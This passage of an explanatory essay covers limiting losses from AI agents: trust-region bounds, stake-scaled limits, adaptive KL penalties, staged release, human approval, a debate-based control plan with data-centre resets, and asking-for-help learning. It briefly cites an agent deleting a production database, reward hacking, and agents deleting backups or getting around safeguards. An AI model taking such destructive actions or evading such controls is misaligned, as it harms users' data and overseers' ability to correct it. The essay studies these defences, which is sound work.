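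A later review below Christiano's post calls the low-stakes problem mostly solved, though it doesn't expect a formal proof. That seems premature. Developers can correct faults they notice, as OpenAI did within days, but this is little evidence that they can correct harms that their feedback rewards and nobody understands.

### The stakes term in trust-region methods

Some reinforcement-learning methods rest on a theorem that already multiplies distance by stakes. They keep each update inside a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for its experience to remain a good guide. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that:

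value of new policy ≥ estimated value − [4γε/(1 − γ)²] × (largest total variation in any situation)²

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and ε is the largest advantage, in absolute value, of any action in any situation. The estimate uses the new policy's actions but assumes that it reaches the same situations as the old policy. The distance is squared because the estimate goes wrong only when the new policy departs from the old one twice, first to reach a different situation and then in what it does there.

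With γ = 0.99, the factor in square brackets is 39,600 times ε. If ε is $1,000 and total variation never exceeds 0.001, the true value can fall short of the estimate by at most about $40. If ε is $100,000, the maximum shortfall is about $4,000, and designers would have to cut the limit on total variation tenfold to get back to $40.

The limit that training enforces leaves out the stakes that appear in the theory. Schulman and colleagues found that the theorem's penalty would make updates very small, so the algorithm they recommend replaces it with a fixed limit on KL divergence that doesn't include ε. The limit applies to the average divergence over situations, because limiting it in every situation was impractical. Recent work on language models does much the same. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the theorem with the largest advantage and the worst-case distance.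 *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from a worst case over prompts, then substitutes an average over each training batch to make the calculation feasible.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added separate limits on costs, such as damage to a robot. If the average KL divergence of an update is at most δ, their idealised update can exceed a cost limit by no more than:

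√(2δ) × γ × ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any situation. Making ε_C ten times smaller allows δ to be 100 times larger with the same guarantee, which is the trade in the opening example. But with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = $1, the cost could still exceed its limit by $1,400.

These guarantees apply to the rewards and costs that designers specify, so ε doesn't account for any loss those figures omit. They also cover only one update at a time.

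### Limits that tighten with the stakes

The performance difference lemma suggests a better use of the stakes term, which is to set a separate limit on total variation in each situation. Suppose a task has 100 decisions and designers accept an extra expected loss of $100, or $1 per decision. They can then set the limit in each situation to $1 divided by the largest difference that the choice there could make to the expected value of what follows.

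| Stakes of the decision | Limit on total variation |
|---|---|
| $1 or less | None |
| $100 | 0.01 |
| $10,000 | 0.0001 |
| $10 million | 0.0000001 |

The agent could choose freely when the stakes are low but would have to follow the reference almost exactly when they are high. The designers would need an upper limit on the stakes of each situation, but they wouldn't have to forecast the effects of every action. They could still get that limit wrong, as PocketOS's founder might have, because he didn't know that the access token could delete data.

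Some recent training methods vary the limit, but by rougher signals than expected loss. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, increase the weight of a KL penalty when an example looks risky. Their risk score s runs from 0 to 1 and comes either from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations or from another language model that judges its answers. The weight is:

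β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

The weight on learning the new task is 1 − β, so risky examples also teach the model less. Five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers to about 97%. The adaptive method held it between 2% and 9%, averaging 5.4%. A fixed constraint averaged 8.8%, so most of the protection did not require adaptation. The two methods tied on one of the five models.

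The risk score reflects how harmful the content looks, not how much depends on the decision. Goel and colleagues also prove, under simplified assumptions, that performance declines at most in proportion to the score's average error. But that average can be small even when the error in one rare, high-stakes situation is large.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) tightens the KL penalty on the tokens that contribute most to the reward, on the grounds that reward hacking is most likely there. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) instead relaxed the penalty on critical tokens, where the task required choices unlike those in the model's earlier training, and this encouraged the model to explore those choices. The model was GPT-2, a small and old language model, trained on simple arithmetic. An agent may have the most to gain where a mistake would do the most damage,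 and a limit that tightens with the stakes gives up some of that gain.

### Practical ways to lower stakes

Most of the available methods come from ordinary engineering and don't require any knowledge of the agent's probabilities.

| Method | How it reduces loss | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Fewer people are affected before anyone detects a fault | The fault appears only later, or only at full scale |
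| Backups and grace periods | People can restore what the agent deletes | The agent can also delete the backups, or the harm is a leak |
| Spending and rate limits | Losses stop growing at a set amount or speed | One cheap act causes a large loss, or many agents fail together |
| Human confirmation | A person can refuse a harmful act | The person can't tell that it is harmful, or approves out of habit |

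The accidents described earlier give some evidence that these methods can limit losses. A staged release would probably have limited CrowdStrike's crash, an automatic cut-off would have limited Knight Capital's losses, and off-site backups saved PocketOS's data. But these cases don't show how often the methods would work against an agent trying to get around them.

A spending limit can bound ρ × k directly. If an agent can lose at most $10,000 a day and staff check its work every evening, it can lose at most $10,000 before they intervene. If the company runs 1,000 copies with the same fault, they could lose $10 million in a day, so the company also needs a combined limit for all the copies.

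Approving agents' actions could take people little time if they had to approve only the irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified individual actions that agents took through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent that took 1,000 typical actions would ask for approval about eight times. About 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

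Anthropic's own model made these classifications from single actions, not from the sequences they formed. The figures also cover only one company's models. Whether an action is reversible may not indicate how much leverage it has.

Experienced users are less willing to approve every step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That can work when a mistake takes an hour to do its damage, but PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds, which left little time to step in.

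*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods in a plan for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. Staff then reset the data centre, which limits how many harmful actions the system can coordinate. During the run, AI systems assess every action through debate, and developers regularly retrain the research system on the results.

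The report is the main way for harm to get out, so the company checks it more strictly and uses it only if it passes n separate debates. If each debate missed 10% of bad reports independently, only one bad report in 100,000 would pass all five of five debates, but if they all missed the same reports, five would be no better than one. Adding debates can also reject more good reports. If each wrongly rejected 5% of them independently, five would reject about 23%.

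Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this plan. It assumes that the data centre is secure, and they say that catching errors that are harmless alone but harmful together may need other methods. They also treat every remaining error as if an adversary had chosen it to do the most harm, so a low error rate is acceptable only if a few errors can't cause a disaster.

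### What lower stakes cost

All these precautions slow useful work. Suppose a security update would stop an attack that costs customers $1 million a day, and a staged release takes three days. The delay costs up to $3 million. If staging would cut the loss from a faulty update from $1 billion to $10 million, it saves $990 million whenever the update is faulty, so it is worth the delay if the chance of a fault is above about 0.3%. If the chance of a fault were one in a million, staging would save only about $990 on average and would not be worth the delay.

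Requiring confirmation can also delay work. An agent working overnight may stop at its first irreversible step and wait until morning. Anthropic found some human involvement in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. It suggests that approving each step is less practical on complex tasks because they have more steps. Precautions may therefore be weakest on the tasks where agents do the most by themselves.

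### When stakes can't be lowered

Some losses remain large whatever precautions people take. Nobody can make a secret private again once it is public, and a surgeon can't try an operation on a small part of the patient first. In these cases, retraining the AI after a mistake is too late to prevent the loss.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid catastrophe at every step. Its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step, so 99.99% safety per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The agent can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that, in general, the agent must either keep asking constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the agent could learn the mentor's policy in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, it can use a method that brings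 both the added risk and the rate of questions toward zero over time.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. In one example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent cannot tell which is which, and trying either may leave it with low reward forever. If the agent can ask a mentor, and what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of questions both approach zero.

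The guarantee may take far too long to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the limit on the average shortfall per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving that average limit takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, but about 4 million times as many when n is 10. The agent must also be able to recognise an unfamiliar situation, and someone who knows what to do in it must be available.
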